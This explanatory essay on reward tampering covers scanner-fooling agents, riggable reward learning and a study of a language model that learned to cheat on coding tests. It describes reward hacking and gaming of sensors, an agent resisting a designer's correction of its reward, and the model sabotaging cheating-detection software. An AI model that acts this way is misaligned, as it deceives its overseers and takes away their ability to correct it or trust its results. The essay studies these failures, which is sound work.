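The current reward function gives −1 for each step of wandering, so the robot rejects the plan to rewrite the function. This protects the function but not its inputs. If the function gives reward when the scanner registers a crate, a robot that fools the scanner still scores well. An agent that judges plans by its current function may also resist a designer who wants to correct a mistake, because a plan that lets her change the function can score badly under the current one.

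In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a broader change, which was to give the agent a utility function over the outcomes of its actions instead of a reward. An agent whose utility depends on full crates reaching customers gains nothing by altering a scanner, because no more crates arrive. If the designers aren't sure which utility function is right, the agent can assign a probability to each and update the probabilities as it learns more.

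Connecting the utility function to the world is difficult. The function has to identify full crates within whatever model the agent has learned, and an agent whose observations can't distinguish full crates from empty ones can't have a subjective goal about the difference. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse more generally when tampering helps an agent achieve its goal, using diagrams that show which parts of the world its decisions can influence.

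### Steering what the reward will be

A designer who can't write the right reward may let the agent learn the reward from people while it works. Silver and Sutton proposed doing this by adjusting rewards through user feedback, and Byrnes objected that the agent could manipulate the user. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, defines when such manipulation is possible.

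Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother is certain to recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. They call this process riggable, because the agent's actions change which reward it should expect to learn. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.

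An agent with a riggable process may even do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother lives far away, and the journey reduces either reward by 2:

| Choice | Value as a banker | Value as a doctor | Reward function learned | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |
| Travel to the mother | 8 | −1 | Banking | 8 |

Travelling is worse for the child whether they become a banker or a doctor, but they still travel because the journey determines which career's value counts.

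An agent can fail to pursue its designer's goal even if the expected reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. For example, a chess program might play white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning as that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the reward and plays to lose.

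Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but given a large enough set of possible environments, it has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, and so leads to the same best behaviour. The researchers also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on a counterfactual. The child could aim for whatever career its parents would have recommended if it had asked in some standard way. It then gains nothing by choosing the more convenient parent, but it may be hard to work out what the parents would have said.

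### Is intrinsic reward easier to tamper with?

Whether an agent's actions can change its reward matters more than where the reward is located. The agent's own computer produces intrinsic reward, but that doesn't mean the agent can alter it. Mathewson describes a design in which evolution sets the reward function and the agent can't modify it during its lifetime. A scanner on a customer's door is outside the robot, but the robot can reach it with its arm.

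The formula used to calculate the bonus matters more. Bonuses that reward an agent for watching a screen of static would also reward a robot for feeding static to its own camera, while a bonus for information gain would not. Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about the delusion box. Of the four idealised agents they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as its designer would want, because it gained no knowledge from observations it had made up.

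Designers may find tampering harder to notice when the reward is intrinsic. If a robot reports a hundred deliveries, its designer can count the parcels, but she has no independent record of which experiences were new to it. In Metoyer's experiment, agents that could satisfy all their appetites with one action did much worse at the task, but he could see this only because he measured task success separately. An intrinsic reward is therefore safer when the designer also has a task score to check, and when she can discard the exploring policy after training.

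### Reward hacking in a language model

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour, which nobody had rewarded, increased at the same time. When asked to help write software for detecting such cheating, the model tried to weaken the software in 12% of attempts.

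In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. This strongly supports Turner's view of what reward does, because both models earned reward for cheating yet behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward alone can't explain what each had learned to pursue. The study is less reassuring about safety, because an error in the reward for one task spread to unrelated behaviour. The researchers had supplied the information about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the study shows that such spread can happen but not how often.

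The cheating doesn't show that the model was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The model may have cheated because it expected a reward, or because training had strengthened cheating as a habit, like picking up rubbish.

An agent might study how it is scored, as Christiano's argument implies, without pursuing the score itself. A student may study the marking scheme in order to cheat, or because the question is unclear and the scheme shows what the examiner wants. To tell these motives apart in an agent, a researcher would have to offer it a choice between getting a high score without doing the task and completing the task without getting the score.
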